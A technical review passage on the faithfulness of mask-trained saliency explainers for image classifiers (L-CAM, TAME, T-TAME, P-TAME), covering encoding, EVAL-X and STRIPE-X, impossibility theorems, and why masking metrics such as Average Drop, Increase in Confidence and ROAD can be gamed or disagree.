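An explainer can fail for reasons such as too few training photographs or an optimiser that stops too early. But even if it reaches the lowest loss its objective allows, its map can leave out evidence that the classifier used. In some cases, the map can preserve the prediction with pixels that contain no evidence.

### Small, sufficient and incomplete

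L-CAM, TAME, T-TAME and P-TAME all minimise a loss that favours a small visible region on which the classifier is confident of its predicted class. Suppose a toy classifier for "fire engine" responds to a ladder and to a hose, each covering a tenth of the photograph. It is 95% confident when either or both are visible, and 5% confident when neither is. With TAME's weights and without the smoothness term, the losses are as follows.

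| Visible region | Confidence | 1.5 × cross-entropy | 2 × area | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.95 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Ladder and hose | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Ladder only | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Hose only | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Nothing | 0.05 | 4.49 | 0 | 4.49 |

As with the two dogs, the best map shows only one cue, here the ladder. The same map is also best for a second classifier that never learned about hoses and responds only to the ladder. Painting over the ladder would change the second classifier's answer but not the first's, and nobody could predict this from the map.

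The area term can also decide which cue appears in the map. Suppose the ladder alone gives 99% confidence and the hose alone gives 95%, but the hose covers only a twentieth of the photograph. The loss is 0.22 for the ladder and 0.18 for the hose, so the best map shows the hose, which is weaker evidence but smaller. With a lighter area penalty, the best map would include the ladder too if showing both cues raised the confidence enough.

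A low loss shows that the classifier still assigns the predicted class to the masked photograph with high confidence. Anyone can confirm this for a particular map by running the classifier on the masked photograph.

### Evidence against the predicted class

A classifier may also use evidence that counts against its answer. Suppose it gives a photograph 60% for "soup bowl", 35% for "espresso" because of a cup handle, and 5% for everything else. If hiding the handle raises "soup bowl" to 90% and lowers "espresso" to 5%, cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.11, and the highlighted area shrinks as well. The best map therefore leaves the handle dark, even though the handle is why the classifier was unsure.

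In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved that a map made for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. In one of their examples, leaving "denies" out of "denies chest pain" in a hospital discharge note might make a patient's chance of readmission look like 80% when it is 55%. Ntrougkas and colleagues expect confidence to rise when P-TAME masks a photograph because the mask should remove features of low relevance to the prediction, but removing the cup handle, which is highly relevant, also raises confidence.

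Using the predicted class instead of the true label does avoid a different fault. When a method uses the true label to make a map, the visible part can predict that label better than the whole input does. Jethani and colleagues proved that this can't happen on average when the map depends only on the input.

They also propose comparing all the class probabilities before and after masking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same. Hiding the handle raises it from 0 to 0.44, so a loss based on it would favour keeping the handle visible. They tested this by revealing the highest-ranked regions first and averaging the log-probability that a separate model gave the true label, where higher is better. On photographs of the retina, FastSHAP scored −1.851 in its usual form and −1.400 with the divergence. On hospital notes, the usual form was slightly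 better, at −0.627 against −0.634. P-TAME's loss isn't designed to reproduce the original confidence either, and Ntrougkas and colleagues give unstable training as the reason.

### How a mask can carry the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied explainers made of two networks that train together. A selector receives the whole image and chooses which pixels to keep, and a predictor receives only those pixels and predicts the class. However, the two networks can learn a code in which the choice of pixels itself signals the class.

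Suppose half the training photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the top corners are always black. The selector recognises the animal 95% of the time. It keeps only the top left corner for a cat and only the top right corner for a dog, and replaces all other pixels with a value that never occurs in photographs, so the predictor can tell which corner was kept. The corner's black pixels are the same in both classes, so they alone would allow only 50% accuracy. But the predictor learns that a visible top left corner means "cat" and is right 95% of the time. A penalty on the number of pixels kept favours this positional code, because showing the animal would take more pixels.

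This is called encoding. The shape of the mask conveys the class, whatever the visible pixels contain. Jethani and colleagues proved that encoding is the best solution for such a pair of networks when the image fully determines the class, there are no more classes than pixels, and the loss includes a penalty for every pixel kept. Under these conditions, the lowest loss requires keeping at most one pixel per image.

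The capacity of such a code is easy to count. With D cells of which at most J stay visible, the number of different masks is

1 + D + D(D − 1)/2 + … + (number of ways to choose J cells from D)

A 14 × 14 grid has 196 cells, so there are 197 masks with at most one visible cell and 19,307 with at most two. With up to two visible cells, the choice of which cells to show is therefore enough to signal any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

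### REAL-X and EVAL-X

To keep the predictor from learning to infer the class from which pixels the selector leaves visible, Jethani and colleagues train it on randomly masked images. Each pixel is hidden with probability one half, independently of the other pixels and of the image, so the positions of the visible pixels contain no information about the class. REAL-X uses this predictor to train a selector, and EVAL-X uses a predictor of the same kind to score any method's selections.

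The experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The control, BASE-X, copies the optimisation of REAL-X but lets the predictor learn from the selector's choices.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X kept a single pixel per image. Its own predictor did almost as well as a model that saw the whole digit (97.8%), while EVAL-X did about as well as guessing among ten digits. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that joint training causes most of the problem, since their procedures are otherwise the same. On chest X-rays, where the two possible answers were an enlarged heart and a normal one, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X.

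Jethani and colleagues proved that the best possible EVAL-X predictor gives the true probability of each class given the visible values. A trained predictor only approximates this. Training hides each pixel with probability one half, which leaves about 392 of a digit image's 784 pixels visible. Images with one visible pixel practically never occur in training, so the prediction for such an image is an extrapolation. In a test with only 11 inputs, they trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets, and EVAL-X scored within 0.03 of those models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result is reassuring for 11 inputs but may not carry over to photographs, which have far more subsets.

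*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows a way to evade EVAL-X's check for encoding on film reviews. The method selects the words most strongly associated with the predicted label and uses nothing from the model except that label. EVAL-X counts a method as encoding if its score falls below a cutoff, and selections of 10 to 100 words stayed above it.

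### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a condition on probabilities. Let v be the region an explanation shows and a the values in it. The explanation encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

P(class | values a in region v, and the explainer chose v) ≠ P(class | values a in region v)

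In the example with the corners, the left side is 0.95 for "cat" and the right side is 0.5.

The definition also covers a subtler case, in which the visible region contains real evidence. Let a, b and c be coin tosses that come up 0 or 1. The class copies a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, in both cases with 90% accuracy. An explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. Given only that a is 1, the probability of class 1 is 70%, because the class copies b half the time. But the explainer's choice to show a reveals that c is 1, which raises the probability to 90%.

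EVAL-X doesn't reliably detect this. Its score is the average log-probability of the correct class given only the visible values, and higher is better. Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts from this score a penalty for the information in the choice of region, multiplied by a large number α (they used 20). The scores for the three coin tosses are as follows.

| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
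|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b it selects | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Whichever of a and b c selects, without c | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But reaching that score here requires two inputs, and under a limit of one input the encoding explanation scores highest. If the probabilities are known exactly and α is large enough, STRIPE-X ranks any explanation that doesn't encode above any that does. In practice another model has to estimate the probabilities, and with α = 20 a small error in the penalty can distort the score badly.

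They repeated the comparison on collages of four patches, two coloured and two with animals, in which a colour determined which animal set the label. With a limit of one patch, REAL-X chose the relevant animal in every image and never the colour, so it still encoded, although it was designed to prevent encoding. This is harder to spot than a black corner because the animal is evidence for the label, and the explanation leaves out only the colour that made that animal count and not the other. Mask-trained explainers have no fixed size limit, but their area penalty encourages the same kind of omission.

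### Frozen classifiers and the shape of the mask

L-CAM, T-TAME and P-TAME keep the classifier fixed, so it can't learn that a visible top left corner means "cat". The proof about single pixels doesn't apply to these explainers because it requires a predictor that adapts to the selector.

But the explainer does adapt, and it can learn to exploit the classifier's existing reactions, such as mistaking an oval cut-out for a balloon. Suppose that in a photograph of a hot-air balloon, the basket and ropes cover 12% of the picture and give 90% confidence. An oval patch of empty sky covers 8% and also gives 90%, purely because of its outline. With TAME's weights, the loss is 0.40 for the basket and ropes and 0.32 for the sky, so the map showing the sky is the better one by this measure.

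This counts as encoding under the definition because sky alone seldom goes with the prediction "balloon", but sky that the explainer chose to show in an oval nearly always does. Puli and colleagues note that the definition works for a model as well as for data, if one takes the class from the model's output instead of the true label. P(class | values a in region v) is then the classifier's average confidence over all photographs that contain those values in that region. A mask-trained explainer never estimates this average and instead uses the classifier's output for one masked photograph. Jethani and colleagues point out that explainers that rely on the original classifier replace the risk of a learned code with the risk of out-of-distribution inputs.

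Rong and colleagues, who introduced ROAD in 2022, used information theory to analyse what a mask's shape reveals. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and its chain rule gives

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information the masked image gives about the class when the mask is already known. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information the mask adds about the class when the masked image is already known. If the masked region is filled with a flat colour and has sharp edges, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is 0 and all the mask's information about the class is available. Ntrougkas and colleagues cite this argument as the reason for ROAD's noisy interpolation,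 which makes the mask harder to recover.

The two classes in the corner example are equally common, so a selector that is always right puts 1 bit of information about the class into the mask. The masked image contains that whole bit with the special filler, but with black filler every masked image is black and reveals nothing about the class, and the third term rises to 1 bit.

The identity is exact for any way of masking, and it applies to faithful maps as well. If a classifier recognises cats by their ears, the outline of a faithful map may contain two triangles. Leakage therefore doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. The identity establishes that the leaked information is present, but not that a frozen classifier responds to it. One could test this by laying the mask from the balloon photograph over a photograph of gravel. If the classifier still predicts "balloon", it is responding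 to the mask's shape.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), proved a more general negative result. It concerns methods that give each input a number and satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: the numbers add up to the model's output minus its average output on baseline inputs, such as a black image.
- Linearity: the numbers for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the numbers for each.

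They also assume that the possible models are flexible enough, which neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, the numbers can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves near the given input, for example whether a small change would raise or lower the output.

Two models with a single input show why. Both output 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the given input of 1. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily, while the second's rises to 1.5 and then falls back to 1. A complete method must assign the input an attribution of 1 in both models, because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. But lowering the input slightly from 1 decreases the first model's output and increases the second's. The proof uses linearity to extend this result to models with many inputs.

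Mask-trained explainers satisfy neither condition. A map with 20 cells at 1 adds up to 20, while a difference in confidence never exceeds 1. Linearity also fails. If one classifier responds only to the ladder and another only to the hose, the average of their best maps has both cues at half brightness. But a classifier that averages their confidences has 95% confidence when both cues are visible and 50% when only one is, so its best map under TAME's loss has both at full brightness.

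The theorems therefore don't apply to L-CAM, T-TAME or P-TAME, but this isn't evidence in their favour, because a simpler argument shows a similar gap. P-TAME's loss uses only the classifier's outputs for whole and masked photographs. If two classifiers produce the same outputs for all of these, the same maps minimize the loss for both, even if moving the ladder slightly would change only one classifier's output. The theorems do apply to exact Shapley values, which are complete and linear and which FastSHAP learns to estimate.

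### What limits encoding

The proof shows that an area penalty favours a one-pixel code when the predictor and selector are trained together. For a frozen classifier, there is no proof that the penalty either favours or prevents such a code. The penalty removes large silhouettes but favours small ones.

A smoothness penalty rules out scattered dots, the easiest code for a predictor that can learn. But a frozen classifier is more likely to respond to shapes it learned from photographs, such as the outline of a balloon or a banana, and those outlines are smooth. The penalty therefore plausibly reduces encoding, but probably not encoding through familiar shapes, which is the kind that matters most here.

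Coarse maps still have enough capacity to encode the class, since even a 7 × 7 grid allows 1,226 masks with at most two visible cells, enough for 1,000 classes. A stronger reason to expect coarse maps to help is that a few blurred cells can't draw a recognisable outline, so a frozen classifier has little to respond to. T-TAME's module also computes each cell's value from the features at that cell, which should make it hard to coordinate an outline across the image. Both arguments are plausible but not proofs, particularly as deep features already depend on much of the photograph.

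ROAR, an older masking test, retrains the classifier on the masked images, so the classifier can learn a code just as a joint predictor does. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that maps with less information about the model can get better ROAR scores. It also finds that simple processing that ignores the model often improves ROAR and ROAD scores by making the maps blurrier. So although a coarse map may encode less, it may also get a better score than it deserves.

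Training on random masks has the strongest support, because at the optimum the predictor provably uses only the visible values. Under a size limit, however, the explanation can still omit the colour patch. This training also requires changing the classifier or training a substitute, so the resulting map explains the new network rather than the original. A vision transformer that tolerates hidden patches well may come close to the same behaviour without retraining, but its predictions could still depend on the mask's shape.

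## Masking tests of trained explainers

We have to measure how often a trained explainer leaves out evidence or exploits the classifier's reaction to a mask, because we can't work this out from theory. Most of the measurements come from masking tests. L-CAM, T-TAME and P-TAME do well on many of these tests, but the tests often give conflicting results, and some closely resemble the explainers' training task.

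### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

Chattopadhay and colleagues introduced these two measures in 2018 together with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. For test image i, let pᵢ be the classifier's confidence in its predicted class when it sees the whole image, and mᵢ its confidence in the same class when the map masks the image. For n images,

AD = (100 / n) × sum of max(0, pᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ

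IC = (100 / n) × number of images with mᵢ > pᵢ

A low Average Drop (AD) and a high Increase in Confidence (IC) count as good because hiding irrelevant background should leave the classifier at least as confident as before.

A percentage in brackets gives the share of pixels kept. At 100% no pixel disappears, but the map still dims the image, so a pixel with a map value of 0.4 keeps 40% of its brightness. At 50% and 15%, only the pixels with the highest map values remain. Here are invented confidences for three photographs:

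| Predicted class | Whole image | 100% | 50% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup bowl | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Rugby ball | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Siamese cat | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| **AD** | | 6.7% | 25.0% | 86.7% |
| **IC** | | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

At the 50% setting, confidence in "soup bowl" falls by 25% and confidence in "Siamese cat" by 50%. The rise for "rugby ball" counts as a drop of zero, so AD is (25 + 0 + 50) / 3 = 25%. Confidence rose for one of the three images, so IC is 33.3%.

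Both measures test whether the highlighted region is sufficient. Jung and Oh proposed a counterpart, Average Drop in Deletion, which hides the highlighted region to test whether it is necessary, so a large drop is good. Gomez and Mouchère include it in their benchmark, but the papers on L-CAM, T-TAME and P-TAME don't use it.

### Maps that score well and explain nothing

Ntrougkas and colleagues report AD and IC together in the T-TAME paper because an all-ones map has a perfect AD(100%) but the worst possible IC, 0%.

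A single black pixel defeats this safeguard. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a "Fake-CAM" that is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it had an AD of 0.15% and an IC of 45.51% with VGG-16. The best real method in the comparison was Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by the confidence it preserves when used as a mask. It had an AD of 26.13% and an IC of 24.75%. Changing one pixel nudges the confidence up or down, and IC counts every rise, however small, so nearly half the images count as successes.

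Poppi and colleagues therefore defined ADCC as the harmonic mean of three quantities: 1 minus AD, 1 minus the map's average brightness, and coherency, which is high if the method returns a similar map when it explains the masked image. Fake-CAM's maps are so bright that its ADCC is practically zero.

But a dimmer fake map can pass this test too. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used a map that was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, its AD and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. If halving a photograph's brightness lowers the classifier's confidence by 10%, the three quantities in ADCC are 0.9, 0.5 and, because the map never changes, 1. Their harmonic mean is 0.73, which is within the range of 0.46 to 0.82 that Poppi and colleagues found for real methods on VGG-16.

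Domeniconi and colleagues also compared the measures against known answers. They trained classifiers to recognise coloured shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class, ran ten explanation methods, and checked how well each measure tracked the overlap between map and shape. AD had the lowest correlation of all the measures, both here and on a second artificial dataset of birds with removable parts. Overlap is an imperfect standard, since a classifier might recognise a triangle by one corner, but this is still a poor result for one of the most widely used measures in the field.

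AD is also hard to compare across papers. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, Poppi and colleagues report 66.42%, while Gkartzonika and colleagues report 32.12%. Their figures for Grad-CAM++ are much closer, at 32.88% and 30.75%. The papers use different test images, but that could hardly double Grad-CAM's score without also changing Grad-CAM++'s substantially, so their Grad-CAM implementations probably differ as well.

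### Tests of order

AHA trains on two tests, deletion and insertion. Both use only the order of the map's values, which removes the advantage of bright maps. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Broadly, deletion tests whether the top regions are necessary, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

These tests expose Fake-CAM on most classifiers. On VGG-16, its deletion score was 32.87%, much worse than the real methods' 8.82% to 11.59%, but its insertion score was 35.70%, clearly better than Grad-CAM's 19.56%. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's values are tied, so that insertion score came from an arbitrary pixel order that depended on the sorting routine.

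Because only the order of the values counts, a map with the values 1, 0.9 and 0.8 gets the same score as one with 1, 0.1 and 0.05. Gomez and Mouchère describe two variants that also use the values themselves, by computing the correlation between each region's map value and the change in confidence when that region is removed or restored.

During deletion, a classifier's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone, or only because the classifier handles blacked-out regions badly. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) was designed to distinguish these causes. It removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new classifier on the modified images, so that blacked-out regions are part of its training data. If the new classifier is still accurate, the removed pixels weren't needed for the task. But ROAR requires a training run for each combination of explanation method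 and share of pixels removed, and the new classifier may learn from evidence that the original didn't use.

ROAD instead keeps the original classifier and replaces the removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. A good map has a low score when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF) and a high score when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). The half-bright fake map does badly because it ranks pixels arbitrarily, so its two scores are about the same.

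The T-TAME paper's formula for these scores averages the classifier's confidence in the predicted class, while the P-TAME paper's formula gives the share of images for which the predicted class still ranks first. For example, if the confidence after removal is 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 for three images, and the predicted class still ranks first in two of them, the score is 28.3% by T-TAME's formula and 66.7% by P-TAME's. MoRF and LeRF values from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

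### T-TAME against seven other methods

The T-TAME paper by Ntrougkas and colleagues compared eight methods per classifier on 2,000 ImageNet images. RISE and Score-CAM are too slow to run on many more. The table omits Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, IIA and the 50% settings. Transformer LRP is the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues. All figures are percentages except the number of forward passes needed for one map.

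| Classifier | Method | AD 100% | AD 15% | IC 100% | IC 15% | MoRF | LeRF | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 32.12 | 84.15 | 22.10 | 2.20 | 21.40 | 71.22 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | Score-CAM | 27.75 | 75.70 | 22.80 | 4.30 | 22.54 | 73.46 | 512 |
| VGG-16 | RISE | 8.74 | 78.70 | 51.30 | 4.45 | 22.78 | 76.08 | 4,000 |
| VGG-16 | L-CAM-Img | 12.15 | 74.23 | 40.75 | 4.45 | 19.32 | 70.75 | 1 |
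| VGG-16 | T-TAME | 9.33 | 73.29 | 50.00 | 5.60 | 17.74 | 73.50 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 13.61 | 78.61 | 38.10 | 3.40 | 25.95 | 80.35 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 11.01 | 78.72 | 39.55 | 3.60 | 28.70 | 78.50 | 2,048 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 11.12 | 82.05 | 46.15 | 3.20 | 23.80 | 80.58 | 8,000 |
| ResNet-50 | L-CAM-Img | 11.09 | 79.41 | 43.75 | 3.90 | 24.62 | 76.69 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | T-TAME | 7.81 | 78.58 | 54.00 | 4.90 | 25.83 | 75.35 | 1 |
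| ViT-B-16 | Grad-CAM | 37.19 | 73.11 | 12.75 | 5.40 | 29.29 | 78.49 | 1 |
| ViT-B-16 | Score-CAM | 38.09 | 77.50 | 15.35 | 4.85 | 35.00 | 67.95 | 768 |
| ViT-B-16 | RISE | 13.52 | 79.56 | 37.00 | 6.85 | 38.77 | 82.81 | 8,000 |
| ViT-B-16 | Transformer LRP | 67.07 | 88.68 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 29.28 | 81.52 | 1 |
| ViT-B-16 | T-TAME | 8.19 | 72.89 | 38.35 | 9.40 | 26.48 | 81.60 | 1 |

By AD and IC, T-TAME is the best method overall. It beats or roughly matches RISE while running the classifier once instead of thousands of times. Some of its leads are tiny. On ResNet-50 at the 15% setting, its AD is 78.58% and Grad-CAM's is 78.61%. Its IC there is 4.90% (98 of 2,000 images), compared with 3.90% (78 images) for L-CAM-Img, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error.

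L-CAM also does well with a much smaller module. The L-CAM-Img row for VGG-16 is for a version with 7 × 7 maps, which Gkartzonika and colleagues added for a fair comparison with RISE's 7 × 7 masks. Its AD(50%) was 37.37%, against 45.56% for the standard version with 14 × 14 maps. They suggest coarser maps are easier to learn. L-CAM-Fm, which masks the feature maps instead of the image, did worse than L-CAM-Img on VGG-16, with an AD(100%) of 16.47% against 12.96%.

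The most striking disagreement between AD(100%) and LeRF is on ViT-B-16. By AD(100%), the classifier's confidence drops 67.07% with transformer LRP and only 8.19% with T-TAME, but their LeRF scores are almost equal, at 81.52% and 81.60%. This is partly because T-TAME's maps for this classifier are bright over large areas and so dim the photograph very little, which keeps the AD(100%) drop small, whereas brightness does not affect LeRF.

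The 50% setting shows that how the tests treat the pixels also matters. Transformer LRP's AD(50%) is 63.19%, so the classifier keeps only about 37% of its confidence when given the highest-ranked half of the pixels. LeRF includes a step that leaves the same half visible. If confidence only falls as pixels are removed, an average of 81.52% is possible only if the classifier is still more than 50% confident at that step. The two tests therefore give very different results for the same visible pixels. They differ in the filler, which is flat grey in one and a blend of the surroundings in the other, and possibly in how much they dim the pixels they keep. The AD of 67.07% is therefore only weak evidence that transformer LRP picks the wrong regions.

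### The odd result on ResNet-50

On ResNet-50, T-TAME ranks first in five of the six AD and IC comparisons and second in the other. But its LeRF is 75.35%, well below Grad-CAM's 80.35%, and only IIA does worse. Domeniconi and colleagues subtract MoRF from LeRF to get a single ROAD score. The same subtraction puts T-TAME first on VGG-16 (55.8 points) and ViT-B-16 (55.1), but seventh of eight on ResNet-50 (49.5, against 56.8 for RISE and 54.4 for Grad-CAM).

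Ntrougkas and colleagues blame the overly smooth maps that ResNet-50's coarse features produce. They argue that these maps identify the important regions correctly but rank the unimportant pixels noisily. LeRF removes the unimportant pixels first and depends only on their order, so this noise worsens the score. The MoRF curves are consistent with this explanation. RISE does better when ROAD removes few pixels, but T-TAME does better once half or more are removed, which would be expected if T-TAME found the right area but ranked the pixels within it imprecisely.

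Coarseness alone can't be the cause, though, because Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet-50 have only 7 × 7 cells, against 28 × 28 for T-TAME, and get the higher LeRF. In the P-TAME paper, Ntrougkas and colleagues even count coarseness as an advantage on MoRF and LeRF. Both arguments could hold if T-TAME has 784 cells to rank but mostly 7 × 7 information to rank them by. Blurry maps may also gain an undeserved advantage on ROAD, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found, which would favour Grad-CAM here.

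### P-TAME and Opti-CAM

The P-TAME paper adds P-TAME itself and Opti-CAM to the comparison. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) computes its map as a weighted sum of feature maps, as class activation mapping does, but searches for new weights for every image. The search masks the image with the map, runs the classifier, and adjusts the weights to maximize the classifier's score for the class. This took 50 forward passes per image in the P-TAME comparison.

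P-TAME's results need some care. Its printed formula for AD leaves out the division by pᵢ, which would change the 25% in the three-photograph example to 21.7%. The figures for older methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are nevertheless identical to those in the T-TAME paper, so this may be only a misprint, but the new figures come without a way to check. On ViT-B-16, some AD and IC rows seem to have slipped. RISE and Ablation-CAM both have the values that the T-TAME paper gives for Score-CAM, and Score-CAM has those of Ablation-CAM. The following table therefore omits all three methods for that classifier. (The T-TAME paper has a slip of its own, an IC(15%) of 36.50% for Ablation-CAM on VGG-16, which the P-TAME paper gives as 3.65%.)

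| Classifier | Method | AD 100% | AD 15% | IC 100% | IC 15% | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 32.12 | 84.15 | 22.10 | 2.20 | 21.34 | 65.76 |
| VGG-16 | RISE | 8.74 | 78.70 | 51.30 | 4.45 | 22.72 | 69.25 |
| VGG-16 | Opti-CAM | 2.23 | 87.97 | 85.91 | 2.18 | 26.24 | 61.21 |
| VGG-16 | T-TAME | 9.33 | 73.29 | 50.00 | 5.60 | 18.55 | 66.93 |
| VGG-16 | P-TAME | 7.11 | 76.06 | 49.06 | 4.76 | 24.78 | 68.34 |
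| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 13.61 | 78.61 | 38.10 | 3.40 | 24.80 | 73.38 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 11.12 | 82.05 | 46.15 | 3.20 | 23.42 | 73.74 |
| ResNet-50 | Opti-CAM | 1.27 | 90.00 | 90.87 | 1.79 | 32.83 | 62.97 |
| ResNet-50 | T-TAME | 7.81 | 78.58 | 54.00 | 4.90 | 24.61 | 68.89 |
| ResNet-50 | P-TAME | 8.35 | 77.53 | 50.00 | 4.81 | 26.13 | 71.27 |
| ViT-B-16 | Grad-CAM | 37.19 | 73.11 | 12.75 | 5.40 | 27.65 | 71.92 |
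| ViT-B-16 | Opti-CAM | 0.15 | 93.36 | 98.07 | 1.88 | 47.62 | 54.51 |
| ViT-B-16 | T-TAME | 8.19 | 72.89 | 38.35 | 9.40 | 24.66 | 74.97 |
| ViT-B-16 | P-TAME | 7.50 | 62.69 | 47.47 | 11.86 | 33.89 | 73.01 |

On the transformer, P-TAME has the best AD and IC at every setting except 100%, where Opti-CAM does better. The slipped rows probably don't affect this, because both papers define IC the same way and RISE's correct value at 100%, 37.00%, is still below P-TAME's 47.47%. On the two convolutional networks, P-TAME is about as good as T-TAME, even though it doesn't use the classifier's internals.

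P-TAME's MoRF scores are weaker. On ViT-B-16, its AD(15%) is ten points better than T-TAME's, but its MoRF is nine points worse. Keeping the pixels it ranks highest preserves the classifier's prediction well, while removing them changes the prediction comparatively little. Both can be true if other parts of the image also support the prediction.

The filler may also be partly responsible. P-TAME's maps have 56 × 56 cells, so masking with them can leave small, ragged holes, which ROAD's interpolation can restore from their surroundings better than large ones. That would raise both MoRF, where lower is better, and LeRF, where higher is better. P-TAME does score higher than T-TAME on both measures for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but its LeRF is slightly lower on the transformer, so the filler can't be the whole explanation.

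The tests conflict most clearly on Opti-CAM. On ViT-B-16 its AD(100%) is 0.15% and its IC(100%), the share of images on which confidence rises, is 98.07%, both nearly perfect. With only the top 15% of pixels visible, however, the classifier loses 93.36% of its confidence, more than with any other method. Opti-CAM's MoRF and LeRF are 47.62% and 54.51%. A random order would give two equal scores on average, so Opti-CAM's order is only a little better than random. Opti-CAM searches for the map that maximises the classifier's score on an image masked by the full map, which is very nearly what AD(100%) and IC(100%) measure, so its maps can do very well on both without ranking the regions well.

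Measures also conflict outside the TAME family. Gomez and Mouchère ran a range of methods and measures on 100 test images and found limited consensus between the measures. Scores varied so much from image to image that they chose not to mark a best method for any measure. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that faithfulness measures have low statistical reliability and that small differences in how researchers compute them change the results significantly. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) tests the measures on deliberately simple baseline maps and reports that only its own new measure passes every check. By that measure, the best of 16 kinds of map is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The paper's finding in favour of its own measure needs independent confirmation, but it is another sign that the choice of measure can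 determine which method ranks first.

### What a good score is evidence of

T-TAME is trained to keep the classifier's confidence in the predicted class high when the map masks the photograph. AD(100%) and IC(100%) score maps on the same criterion and use the same filler. Grad-CAM and transformer LRP were not tuned to either. A better AD score for T-TAME therefore shows that its training worked, but is only indirect evidence about whether its maps are more faithful.

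Training on a loss that resembles AD doesn't guarantee a good AD score. Gkartzonika and colleagues also trained L-CAM-Img with cross-entropy alone, the part of the loss most like AD, and its AD(100%) worsened from 12.96% to 18.01% on VGG-16 and from 11.09% to 15.93% on ResNet-50. The likely reason is min–max scaling. Without an area penalty, training may end in a nearly all-ones mask, with values between, say, 0.97 and 0.99. The test stretches those values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the map much darker than the mask that training optimised. To do well, an explainer therefore has to learn more than how to keep the classifier confident under its unscaled mask, although the 50% and 15% settings still reward the same general skill of keeping the classifier confident with fewer pixels.

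Tuning adds a second overlap, since Ntrougkas and colleagues tuned T-TAME on AD(15%) and IC(15%), and P-TAME on MoRF and LeRF. In both papers, some of the measures used in the comparison had already been used to choose the explainer.

This probably matters less than it seems for T-TAME. Its final loss weights are the same as L-CAM's, which Gkartzonika and colleagues set by looking at the size of the loss terms on the training images, without using AD or IC. Tuning the learning rate and the number of epochs could still have helped. P-TAME's tuning had no obvious benefit either. Among the eight methods in its paper, it ranks seventh on MoRF for VGG-16, sixth for ResNet-50 and fifth for ViT-B-16.

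The standard defence is that the test images were separate from those used for training and tuning. This rules out the possibility that the explainers memorised good masks for the test photographs, and it guards against tuning to the quirks of a small sample. But the separation is not quite clean. T-TAME's experiments with different layers and masking orders evidently used the test images, because their figures for the final design are exactly the same as those in the main comparison. If those experiments guided the design, the test images had some influence on it. The L-CAM and TAME papers had also used the same 2,000 images before.

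Testing on new images shows that an explainer's skill carries over, but not what that skill is, so the main objection remains. An explainer that had learned to cut out balloon-shaped patches of sky would do the same on new photographs, and the classifier would be just as confident. A faithful map can also lose points on any photograph, new or old. In the earlier soup bowl example, IC rewards the map that hides the cup handle, even though the classifier relied partly on the handle.

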